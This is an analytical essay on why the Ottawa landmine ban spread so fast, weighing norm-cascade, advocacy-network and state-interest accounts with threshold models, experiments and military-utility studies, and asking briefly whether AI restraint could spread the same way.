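# Why national landmine bans spread so fast, and whether restraint on AI could spread the same way

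## The landmine ban and three explanations of its spread

An antipersonnel landmine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, bans the weapon outright, and most of the world's countries have joined it. Support for the ban grew unusually fast. The political scientist Kenneth Rutherford points out in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000) that every government still regarded the mine as a legal weapon in 1994. In December 1997, more than 120 governments signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. This was unusual, because the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had come about largely because the major powers wanted them.

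### The weapon

Armies traditionally used anti-personnel mines for defence, to guard a position, slow an advance or push attackers onto ground covered by the defenders' guns. Some mixed them with anti-vehicle mines so that the enemy could not safely remove the larger mines. Most of the victims were soldiers. Rutherford dates the change to the Vietnam War, after which poorly trained forces in long civil wars took up mines because they were cheap and simple. Guerrillas in Afghanistan used them to drive people off the land. In Bosnia, Croat and Serb forces laid them to stop refugees from coming home. Hardly anyone mapped or marked these minefields.

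Nobody has to fire a mine, which is why mines go on harming civilians after a war. The trigger responds to a child's weight much as it does to a soldier's. Jody Williams coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, she grants that a commander may have a sound military reason to lay a mine for a day's battle, or even for two months of fighting. But the mine is still live when peace comes. In Syria, for example, large numbers of people went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and mine casualties there rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

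Worldwide, mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. The ICBL counts the two hazards together, so the toll from antipersonnel mines alone is lower. At least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected antipersonnel mines in the ground, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British clearance charity. The mines also keep people away from farmland, water and clinics. People who survive a blast usually need an amputation and a long hospital stay. Rutherford cites a study of Red Cross hospitals in which treating 100 mine injuries took about 103 units of blood, compared with 45 for 100 war wounds of all kinds.

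The number of mines in the ground in the 1990s is much less certain. A UN demining expert thought there might be more than 200 million, while in 1998 the US State Department estimated 59 to 69 million. Rutherford, who testified at a US Senate hearing on landmines in 1994, doesn't oppose the campaign, but he concedes that many of the numbers in circulation were inflated. For instance, early estimates said Iraqi forces laid 9 million mines in the Gulf War, but a later survey found about 1.7 million.

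### What the treaty forbids

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They also promise not to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer them, or help anyone else do any of these things (UN Mine Action Service, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer of Anti-Personnel Mines*). Each member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear the mines on its own territory, though the other members can vote to extend the second deadline by up to ten years at a time. The treaty doesn't allow reservations, the formal exceptions that governments often attach when they join a treaty, so a state has to accept the whole ban or stay out.

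The treaty's definition covers only mines that go off through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even with an anti-handling device, a booby trap that fires when someone tampers with the mine. Members may also keep the minimum number of antipersonnel mines needed for training deminers and developing clearance methods. Williams names both provisions among the campaign's worries, along with the fact that the treaty does not bind rebel groups directly.

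Enforcement is light. Members report every year on their stocks and mined areas, and they must pass domestic laws that punish violations. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation, and a majority of members can send up to nine experts to investigate. There are no routine inspections. Rutherford writes that non-governmental organizations (NGOs) preferred this because they expected more states to sign a treaty without intrusive checks.

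A member can also leave. It has to explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, and the exit takes effect after six months. If it is at war when the six months are up, it stays bound until the war ends. Five members on or near Russia's borders have recently used the withdrawal clause.

### From the first calls to a treaty in force

In January 1991 the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, an American aid group, told the US Senate about landmine survivors in the refugee camps on Cambodia's border and called for a ban. Later that year the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International decided to build an international campaign. In October 1992 they joined Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and MAG in calling for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of landmines.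 This launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which grew to about a thousand organizations in sixty countries by the time of the treaty.

A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement, already set some rules on when and how armies could lay mines. But commanders had to judge in the middle of a battle whether the rules applied, and Williams thinks few soldiers trying to save their own lives stop to consult the laws of war. After fifteen years, only 52 states had ratified the convention.

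The ICBL and sympathetic governments first tried to strengthen this convention. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, and Russia, India, China and the United States all said they still needed mines and would discuss only restrictions. A review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in October without agreement on mines. The talks resumed in Geneva and in May 1996 produced an amended protocol that tightened restrictions but did not ban mines. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms talks, had the same problem because it also works by consensus. In 1997, Mexico alone kept landmines off its agenda.

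Some states had begun to act on their own. Belgium passed the first national law for a complete ban in March 1995. In October 1996 Canada gathered governments and campaigners in Ottawa, and on the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the governments to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa process, took about fourteen months and bypassed the forums that required consensus. States that wanted a ban wrote the text, and the others could not veto it.

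In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a binding ban, according to a Bulgarian government summary. The resolution was not binding, and many of those 155 governments did not sign the treaty a year later. Experts met in Vienna in February 1997 to discuss a text. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, 154 countries sent representatives to a conference in Brussels in June, where 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of formal negotiations on an Austrian draft. The negotiations took place in Oslo from 1 to 18 September. The United States took part and asked for changes including an exception for Korea and a later starting date. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported at the time that the pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected the US amendments. Eighty-nine states adopted the text.

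A total of 122 states signed the treaty at Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the total as 133 when the treaty closed for signature. A signature only announces an intention, and a state is not bound until it ratifies. The treaty needed 40 ratifications and then a wait of about six months, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Rutherford calls that the fastest start of any major international agreement up to then. Today 162 countries belong. The five powers that refused in 1997 are still outside, and Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention* (2024) lists all five as important past or present producers or users of landmines.

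Williams concluded that small and middle powers, working with civil society, can deal with humanitarian problems at "breathtaking speed". People who want binding limits on AI development look to the landmine ban because it spread from country to country while the strongest states held back. One such limit would be a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything) that still permits narrower tools. Whether AI restraint could spread the same way depends on what drove the landmine ban. Pressure among governments might work again, but the low military value of landmines would not carry over to AI.

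### Three explanations

One explanation is the norm cascade. A norm is a shared standard of how a proper state behaves. Norm entrepreneurs, the people or organizations who promote a new norm, first have to win over governments slowly, one at a time. Once support reaches a tipping point, other states adopt the norm mainly because others have. They want to belong, to look respectable at home and abroad, and to avoid being grouped with the states everyone is criticizing. On this view, a government with no landmine problem, no local campaign and no particular opinion about mines might still have signed in December 1997, because by then decent governments were expected to sign. The process continues even if a few states, including powerful ones, hold out.

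Rutherford offers another explanation, crediting a transnational advocacy network, meaning campaigners, officials and experts in several countries who work for a shared cause. He argues that NGOs got landmines onto the agenda of governments that had ignored the issue, and that they turned a military question into a humanitarian one, on which doctors, refugee workers and survivors had standing to speak. He thinks states would not have discussed a ban without the NGOs. Axworthy said much the same to the campaigners in Ottawa in 1996, but this is not strong evidence, since he was a minister thanking his guests. Rutherford presents his argument as an account of how the issue came before governments, and he calls the further claim, that states signed because of the NGOs' work, hypothetical.

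These two explanations overlap, because campaigners may act as the norm entrepreneurs who drive the early stage of a cascade. They differ on whether the ban could then spread from government to government on its own, or whether someone still had to persuade each new country.

The state-interest account comes from neorealism, the school of international relations that explains what states do by their power and their need for security, so it doesn't rely on campaigners or norms. On this account, states joined the ban if they could give up mines with little military loss, and otherwise stayed out. The end of the Cold War helps explain the timing, since smaller states had less to fear and less reason to follow a superpower's lead. The regional pattern gives the account some support. By Rutherford's figures, 12 of the 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa had not signed in March 1999,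 against 2 of 35 in the Americas. Rutherford rejects the account as a whole because it cannot explain why anybody raised the question of mines in the first place, but he accepts a good part of it when he writes that most signatories gave up nothing they needed for their defence.

The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Norm cascade | Transnational advocacy | State interest |
|---|---|---|---|
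| Who joins first | States where people at home press for a ban | States where campaigners can reach ministers and the press | States with few mines or little use for them |
| When joining speeds up | After the tipping point, even in states with no campaign | When and where campaigners put in the most work | When the mine loses military value, whatever other states do |
| Who stays out | States that care little for the approval of those already in | States that shut campaigners out of defence policy | States with hostile neighbours or wars to fight, however strong the campaign |
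| What a member does when it feels threatened | Stays, because leaving would cost it standing | Stays if campaigners can still make leaving costly at home | Leaves, or uses mines anyway |

Many signatures fit all three explanations. A small country with no mines and no enemies, which had heard from the ICBL and watched its neighbours sign, would have joined under any of them, so counting such countries doesn't help distinguish the explanations. Mine producers that signed are more useful cases, as are countries that did not sign despite a large and well-connected campaign. The explanations differ most in the bottom row, but that row was hard to check for a long time because few members had reason to fear an invasion.

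## How norm cascades are supposed to work

Two political scientists, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), proposed the cascade explanation in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They borrowed the word "cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and drew their theory from existing research, using women's suffrage and the laws of war as their main illustrations. They also used landmines as an example while governments were still ratifying the treaty, so the ban helped to shape the theory and can't count as an independent test of it.

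Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm from what states do. A norm can exist while some states break it, and one sign that it exists is that those states feel they have to explain themselves. For instance, the United States gave reasons for keeping mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink argue it would not have needed to do if there were no norm against mines.

### Emergence, cascade and internalization

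The first stage, emergence, depends on norm entrepreneurs such as the Swiss banker Henry Dunant. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them to stop. People like Dunant often gain nothing from their work, and Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain their motives without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea.

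They also need an organization to work through. Some build their own, as the landmine campaigners did. Others work inside an existing body such as the World Bank, where the staff's training affects which norms they consider. Many of the bank's economists resisted antipoverty norms because they couldn't quantify the costs and benefits. NGOs can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so at this stage they rely mainly on persuasion, and governments seldom act unless people at home press them.

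Once the norm has tipped, much of the pressure to adopt it comes from governments that already have. They praise others for following and criticize them for holding back, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives, while international organizations and campaigners monitor who complies. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization. They think "contagion" is too passive a word for it, because it leaves out the people applying the pressure.

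Governments give in to pressure to adopt a norm because they want to belong and because their standing abroad affects their standing at home. Citizens judge their rulers partly by comparing their country with others and listening to what foreigners say about it. Leaders may also want to think well of themselves.

In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether medical staff deserve protection in war. Lawyers, soldiers and officials learn the rule in their training and apply it out of habit, rather than because of outside pressure. Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement never reached a tipping point, even though it shared many of its organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes.

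Women's suffrage is the clearest example of a cascade. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York, and 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The change in the kind of country that joined is better evidence of a cascade than the change in pace. Before 1930, no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries adopted it without any such pressure. Some of these later countries were new states, though, or were rewriting their constitutions after the Second World War, so peer pressure was probably not the only cause.

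### When a norm tips

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict where or when they will. They offer two tentative hypotheses.

One is about numbers. Tipping, they suggest, rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were about a third of those then in existence. For landmines they count 60 supporters of a ban by May 1997, again about a third, and they place the cascade between that month and the signing in December. (They write that 124 states ratified the treaty in December. In fact 122 signed it, and most ratified later.)

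The match is less impressive than it looks. Any ban that gets more than 120 signatories has to pass 60 first, and adoption is often fastest somewhere in the middle, whatever drives it. If mines were losing their military value everywhere at a steady pace, and most governments had fairly similar needs, joining would start slowly, speed up and then tail off even if no government imitated another.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful marker of critical mass, since a treaty usually needs a set number of ratifications before it takes effect. The landmine treaty took effect almost fifteen months after the signing in Ottawa, much too late to mark critical mass.

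The other hypothesis is about which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 could well have contributed to the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in this sense, but a state can also be critical because of its moral standing. South Africa under Nelson Mandela had such standing, and its support influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

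However, a cascade needs only some of the critical states. The United States, Russia and China were surely critical by the first definition, and the ban spread without them. If the hypothesis sets no minimum number of critical states, it's hard to see what evidence would count against it.

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms against bodily harm to innocent or vulnerable people seem to spread well across cultures, especially when the chain from cause to injury is short, as it is between a mine and an amputated leg. Clear and specific rules should spread more easily than complicated ones, and it helps if the new norm resembles an old one, as the ban on chemical weapons resembled an earlier ban on poison. The political scientist Richard Price disagreed that a norm's content determines whether it spreads, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remained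 legal.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

None of this explains why a small increase in support should suddenly bring in everyone else. The sociologist Granovetter had already explained this for crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, everyone faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to join a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that has to act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks and that person joins. Cautious people wait for a larger crowd because the police are then less likely to catch any one person.

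Suppose ten states are considering a ban, with thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The state at 0% joins without waiting for the others. Membership is now 10%, so the state at 10% joins. That raises membership to 20%, so the state at 20% joins, and so on until all ten have joined.

If one state becomes slightly more cautious, and its threshold rises from 10% to 20%, the state at 0% still joins but no other state is willing to be second. Membership stays at 10%, so the process stops at one state, although the average threshold has risen by only one percentage point. If the original thresholds are kept, except that the three states with the highest thresholds will now never join, the other seven still join and the process stops there.

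Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, everybody riots. If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what people wanted from what the group did. Similarly, 122 signatures on a treaty don't show that 122 governments had come to think mines were wrong, and a ban that only one state joins may have come very close to attracting many.

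The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by round t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The result can jump. Granovetter tried bell-shaped thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As long as the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, stayed below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that value, nearly everybody did. So the model gives no reason to expect every group to tip at one particular share, such as a third. The tipping point depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, which nobody can observe directly for states.

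Some people also have more influence than others. A man with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 out of 100 people rioting will stay out. But if his friends count double with him, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the weighted share is 52.5%, and he joins. A critical state could have a similar effect if its neighbours give its decision extra weight. Unequal influence can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter and his co-workers added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most of their simulations was one rioter.

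Cascades look very fragile in this model, perhaps too fragile, because everyone follows their threshold exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds occasional mistakes, so that some people join too early and others drop out. In simulations of a crowd of 100 at the critical spread of 12.2, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when nobody made mistakes. With an average error rate of about 3%, the cascades reached practically everyone within 25 rounds, because when one stalled, someone eventually joined early and set it going again.

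Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. But there are nearly 200 states, and governments sometimes act earlier than expected, after an election or because a minister takes up a cause. A gap that would stop a cascade among ten states might not stop one across the whole world, though it could still stop one within a region.

### Cost and pressure in one formula

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given and doesn't ask where they come from. For states, a simple formula can show how the cost of giving up a weapon might enter. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. Suppose that joining costs a state c, mostly in military terms, and brings it a benefit b of its own, such as fewer injured civilians or approval from voters. Suppose also that members put pressure on non-members, and that this pressure grows in proportion to the membership until it reaches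 s when all the others have joined. If a share p has joined so far, the state joins once

b + s × p ≥ c.

Its threshold is therefore

(c − b)/s.

A state that gains at least as much as it loses by joining has a threshold of zero or less and joins without pressure. If a state would lose more than its gain and the full pressure combined, its threshold is above 100% and it never joins.

In the earlier example, each of the ten states has a benefit of 2, their costs run from 2 to 11, and s is 10. The table shows what happens when these values change.

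| Change from the starting point | States that join |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One state's cost rises from 3 to 4 | 1 |
| The same, but campaigners raise that state's benefit from 2 to 3 | 10 |
| The three highest costs rise to 13 | 7 |
| The same, but full pressure doubles to 20 | 10 |
| Pressure disappears | 1 |

The cascade and the state-interest account can thus belong to one model, and the disagreement is about how large its terms are. If s is close to zero, each government weighs its own b against its own c, regardless of who else has signed. If s is large compared with the differences in c between states, most thresholds lie between 0 and 100%, and each new member brings others in. Campaigners can raise b by winning over voters, lower c by persuading officers that mines are of little use, or raise s by publicizing who hasn't signed. Evidence that states lost little by giving up mines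 therefore isn't evidence against a cascade, because a state with a lower c will join after fewer others have.

The formula also covers departures. If a neighbour turns hostile, c rises and so does the threshold. A member wants to leave once its threshold exceeds the share of states still inside, and each departure slightly reduces the pressure on the rest. Granovetter mentions this possibility for riots and calls it a reverse bandwagon.

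Some historical evidence suggests that s is above zero even in the laws of war. In *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules*, Mantilla used several archives to study how the main rules protecting civilians entered international law in the 1970s. He credits pressure led by Third World and socialist states, and a face-saving reaction to it that he calls leadership capture.

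### Experiments with committed minorities

Researchers can test with real people whether a determined minority can overturn an established convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random, and both partners saw the same face and typed a name for it. They earned 10 cents each if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer. Every group soon settled on one name. Then confederates working for the researchers began to type a different name and stuck to it whatever happened.

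When the confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. When they made up 25 to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players switched, and at 31% everyone did. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference.

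That is a sharp result from only ten groups. It fits the team's prediction, which came from a model in which people use the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters. But the 25% depends on the model's assumptions. Centola and colleagues calculate that if people remember a hundred encounters, the minority needs to be about 40%. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. The team warns that 25% is not a universal value. An online critique, *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, objects to headlines that nonetheless announced a 25 percent tipping point for social change.

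Later work with simulated agents has also found that the share of people needed to overturn a convention varies. In the model of *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), this share grows with the length of people's memory. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeated the test with groups of AI language models and found that the critical size depended on which name the minority was trying to displace. One population dropped its weaker name without any committed minority. A review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), found estimates from 3.5% to 40% in different studies.

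The 25% in the experiment and the one third in Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis measure different things. The 25% is the share of unconditional supporters needed to start a cascade, while the one third includes everyone who has joined so far. The confederates in the experiment never changed their position, and nobody had to persuade them. The 60 governments that supported a landmine ban in May 1997 could have changed their minds, and some may have joined because others had.

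The naming game also leaves out most of what makes a weapons ban difficult. Players had no stake in either name, so they lost nothing by switching once others had switched. An army that relies on mines loses something by giving them up, no matter how many other armies do the same. Players were also anonymous and equal, whereas governments know who has signed, have allies and enemies, and answer to voters and generals.

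Finnemore and Sikkink base their argument about conformity and esteem on psychological research on individuals, and they concede that it is difficult to generalize from this to states. They respond that campaigners often target individual leaders, who can feel embarrassment like anyone else. That is plausible for a foreign minister who has to face the press, but less so for a general staff.

### Leadership and praise

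The political scientist Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, accepts that the landmine ban cascaded but argues that NGOs and a few leading governments engineered the cascade, and that it began earlier than scholars had supposed. She places the take-off in April 1996, when 29 states, or 15% of the total, supported an immediate ban. She makes the same argument about the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area.

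So few states had joined that there was no crowd to follow, and staying out was still normal. Petrova thinks governments joined at this stage because they wanted to be leaders. Campaigners encouraged them by naming and praising those that came forward, which she considers more important early on than naming and shaming those that didn't.

Scholars usually credit Canada, western Europe and Scandinavia for the two bans, and treat developing countries as latecomers. In *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, Petrova instead describes African and Latin American governments as champions of the bans, drawn in by the chance to show their independence and raise their status.

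On this view, opposition from the great powers could even help a ban spread. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the American refusal as an obstacle that did not stop the cascade. For Petrova, it helped smaller states stand out, because a government could show its humanitarian credentials by doing what the United States would not. NGOs encouraged this by drawing attention to American obstruction and urging governments to compete for the lead. Smaller states would have had less to gain by stepping forward if a superpower had led the ban.

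Praise for leaders can help start a cascade because it is worth most at the beginning, before many states have joined and peer pressure has grown. A state gets little credit for being the hundredth to sign. In the ten-state example that stopped at one member, the next state faced a cost of 4, with a benefit of 2 and peer pressure worth 1, so it was short by 1. If praise makes up the difference, that state joins and the other eight follow.

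The two accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. Finnemore and Sikkink also list praise among the tools of socialization, and they expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. A take-off at 15% also does not disprove the one-third hypothesis, because each side chose its date in retrospect and used a different criterion. Petrova dates the take-off from Canada's decision to call a meeting outside the CCW, while Finnemore and Sikkink date it from the month when support reached a third.

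Praise is also a small reward. It might persuade a government that was already close to joining the ban, but it is unlikely to persuade one that relies on mines to slow an invasion. Even an engineered cascade therefore depends on how many governments had little use for mines.

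## The argument from low military cost and state interest

Belgium, Germany and Canada were among the first governments to back a ban, and none of them was using antipersonnel mines in military operations. Canadian troops had laid minefields in the Korean War, and NATO had planned to use mines against a Warsaw Pact attack in central Europe, but by the mid-1990s the pact no longer existed. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes Sweden's army chief, General Åke Sagrén, who said in 1994 that the mines were not vital to Swedish defence. He also asked his government to withdraw one type because it was as dangerous to his own soldiers as to the enemy.

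Richer armies had other ways to guard a position, such as sensors and artillery. Groves and Bromund (2010) point out in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that many of the states that joined also relied on the United States for their defence. The states that valued mines stayed out. Groves and Bromund conclude that a ban among states that have already given up a weapon "serves no purpose".

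If this argument is right, the speed of the ban isn't surprising. Most governments had almost nothing to lose, so a little pressure was enough to get them to join, though no amount would have persuaded Russia or China. But the argument depends on how useful the mines were, and soldiers disagreed about that.

### What the mines were worth in battle

The ICRC had already decided in February 1994 to support a total ban. It commissioned the study because it could find no published research on whether the mines worked. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the UN on demining, wrote the main text. The study covers 26 conflicts since 1940, uses only open sources, and considers whether armies followed the rules for laying mines and whether the mines affected the outcome.

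Blagden found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines played a major part in the outcome. In the Gulf War, American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi minefields, and the 1st Infantry Division did it in two. Chinese infantry in Korea often attacked straight through the minefields around UN positions, as did young Iranian volunteers in the Iran–Iraq War. Mines also harmed the armies that laid them. Soldiers in Korea wandered into their own minefields, and some patrols were so afraid of the "safe lanes" that they went no further than the edge. A minefield also needs constant watching, because an unwatched one doesn't keep anybody out, and constant repair, because rain, erosion and animals damage it.

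Eight serving and retired officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions in February 1996. Blagden was one of the eight, and all of them spoke in a personal capacity, which weakens their endorsement. At another ICRC meeting two years earlier, military experts had unanimously agreed that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative.

Some of the study's details are also doubtful. It repeats the inflated early estimate of how many mines Iraq laid. It reports few, if any, coalition casualties from mines in the Gulf War, but *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, gives 81 American casualties from mines, or 6% of the US total. Australia's defence minister wrote to the ICRC to dispute its account of Australian minefields in Vietnam. He said his army had fenced, marked and recorded them, and had cleared them before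 it left.

The bigger problem is with the test itself, since hardly any single munition decides a war and a weapon can be worth having without doing so. General Sir Hugh Beach, a retired British engineer officer who opposed antipersonnel mines, made a more careful claim to the House of Commons in 1995. He accepted that the mines have some military value because they make an anti-tank minefield slightly better at delaying an enemy and slightly harder to breach, but he thought this gain far too small to justify the suffering.

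The US Defense Department had also commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. *The Military Utility of Landmines* (Biddle, Klare and Rosenfeld 1994) concluded that antipersonnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines. Biddle and his colleagues thought antipersonnel mines would be too valuable to negotiate away only if an army was defending and the attackers got close to its positions, left their vehicles and assaulted on foot, with the infantry moving separately from the armour. They doubted that future wars would look like this.

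American forces took more than 2.2 million mines of all types to the Gulf for the 1991 war, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. They used about 118,000, or roughly one in twenty, and POGO describes the benefit as unclear. But the coalition was mostly attacking, so the war was a poor test of a defensive weapon.

In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, published an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. They argued that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane. Their experience gives the letter some weight, but it was a statement of opinion and contained no new data. The officers could speak freely because they were retired, but they also no longer had to answer for losing a position.

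### The case for keeping them

Serving commanders tended to disagree with the letter. General Wesley Clark, who then led US forces in Europe, told the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, that his field commanders counted on mines that destroy themselves after a set time. The council recommended that the United States keep these mines until it had a replacement. A NATO study also concluded that giving up antipersonnel mines without an adequate alternative would increase casualties and the risk of losing important ground.

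The NATO study drew on computer simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Battlefield Utility of Antipersonnel Landmines and Proposed Alternatives* (Crandley, Greenwalt and colleagues, 2002) sets out the analysis behind the American contribution. In one simulation that Groves and Bromund describe, an isolated American platoon defended the edge of a wood against two companies of infantry on foot, which outnumbered it about seven to one. With a minefield in front of the platoon, the attackers lost 94% of their force and never took the position. Without the minefield, they lost 25% and took the position every time.

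That is a huge effect, but the scenario was close to ideal for the mine. A small force was defending a fixed position against infantry who attacked on foot at close range. These are among the conditions Biddle's team had listed. The simulation doesn't contradict the 1994 study, because it shows how much the mines help when those conditions hold, while Biddle's team was asking how often they would hold.

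The Pentagon replied that it wanted mines in Korea to help stop a North Korean invasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* records that the United States wished to keep long-lived mines there, and self-destructing ones elsewhere, until it had alternatives. The treaty's ban on assisting other users would also have complicated joint defence with South Korea. But James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American troops in Korea and who signed the open letter, disputed the Pentagon's case, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. Mines also had a mixed record in the Korean War, when Chinese infantry often got through minefields.

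Groves and Bromund write that even the ICRC concedes that no alternatives to mines exist. They base this on Blagden's admission that no single substitute did everything a mine does, but they leave out the rest of his sentence, in which he doubts that the mine does everything either. Blagden also described substitutes that armies had already used. On one border, South African forces mounted fragmentation charges on posts six metres high and connected them to sensors and to a soldier in an armoured post, who had to confirm each shot. The forces claimed that the system caused no accidental deaths.

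Antipersonnel mines thus seem to have been of little use in most wars, but quite useful to outnumbered infantry holding a fixed line. That supports the sceptics' view that most governments gave up little by joining, but it doesn't show that they gave up nothing. Eight countries ran simulations for the NATO study, and seven of them (Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) had signed the treaty. After the signing, Canadian defence researchers were still asking, in *Tactical Impact of Removing AP Mines Study*, whether the army's other weapons could do the mines' work.

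### Do bans make other weapons look acceptable?

Some critical security scholars agree with the realists that mines had little value to strong states, but draw the harsher conclusion that the campaign succeeded because it suited those states. In their view, Western armies could do without crude mines, and the stigma on crude weapons made precise, expensive ones look humane by comparison, which helped to justify the wars those armies fought after the Cold War. Meanwhile, governments relaxed controls on the trade in larger weapons, which attracted much less protest.

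In *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (2018), the political scientist Neil Cooper describes how arms trade rules in the age of empire helped determine which people could legitimately own and use which weapons. He argues that humanitarian arms control can coexist with racism or imperial violence and fit comfortably with what he calls liberal militarism.

Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, rejects both the realist and the critical view. Immanent critique means judging an institution by the standards it already professes. The laws of war tell armies to spare civilians, and campaigners used that principle to criticize armies' use of mines and cluster munitions. In her view, this opened decisions about weapons to public debate, where previously a closed circle of commanders and diplomats had made them. She argues that the resulting treaties restrained American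 policy and damaged its legitimacy, whereas the critical view implies that they should have strengthened it.

Self-destructing mines are a good test of this dispute, because a treaty designed to favor high-tech armies would have exempted them. The mine ban treaty prohibits them along with other mines. The United States had developed them as a responsible alternative to ordinary mines, and the Defense Department reported a self-destruct rate of 99.99%, based on tests of about 67,000 mines. The Heritage Foundation's *Why A Global Ban On Land Mines Won't Work* argued in the 1990s that such mines were not part of the problem. By 2010 the Defense Department was paying two companies to develop weapons that complied with the treaty, although the United States hadn't joined it.

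The critics are partly right, though. The treaty didn't ban anti-vehicle mines or charges that a soldier sets off by hand, and the ICRC recommended the hand-fired charges as an acceptable substitute. Petrova herself grants that the campaigns didn't fundamentally challenge the laws of war. But a ban can leave other weapons looking respectable without being designed to, and the critics' explanation of this ban's success works only if that effect was intended.

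### Price's reply to the realists

In his 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price offered two objections to the idea that states simply followed their security interests. First, insecure states such as Angola, Cambodia and Croatia committed to the ban even though they had recent or continuing wars and armies that used mines. Second, dozens of states renounced mines before a treaty seemed likely.

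The three insecure states rule out a simple version of the sceptics' argument, in which only safe countries joined. But they were also among the countries worst affected by mines. In Angola, minefields surrounded entire villages. In the formula from the last section, both the cost c and the state's own benefit b were high for them. A government could have signed because it wanted the mines gone and hoped for help clearing them, without caring what other governments thought.

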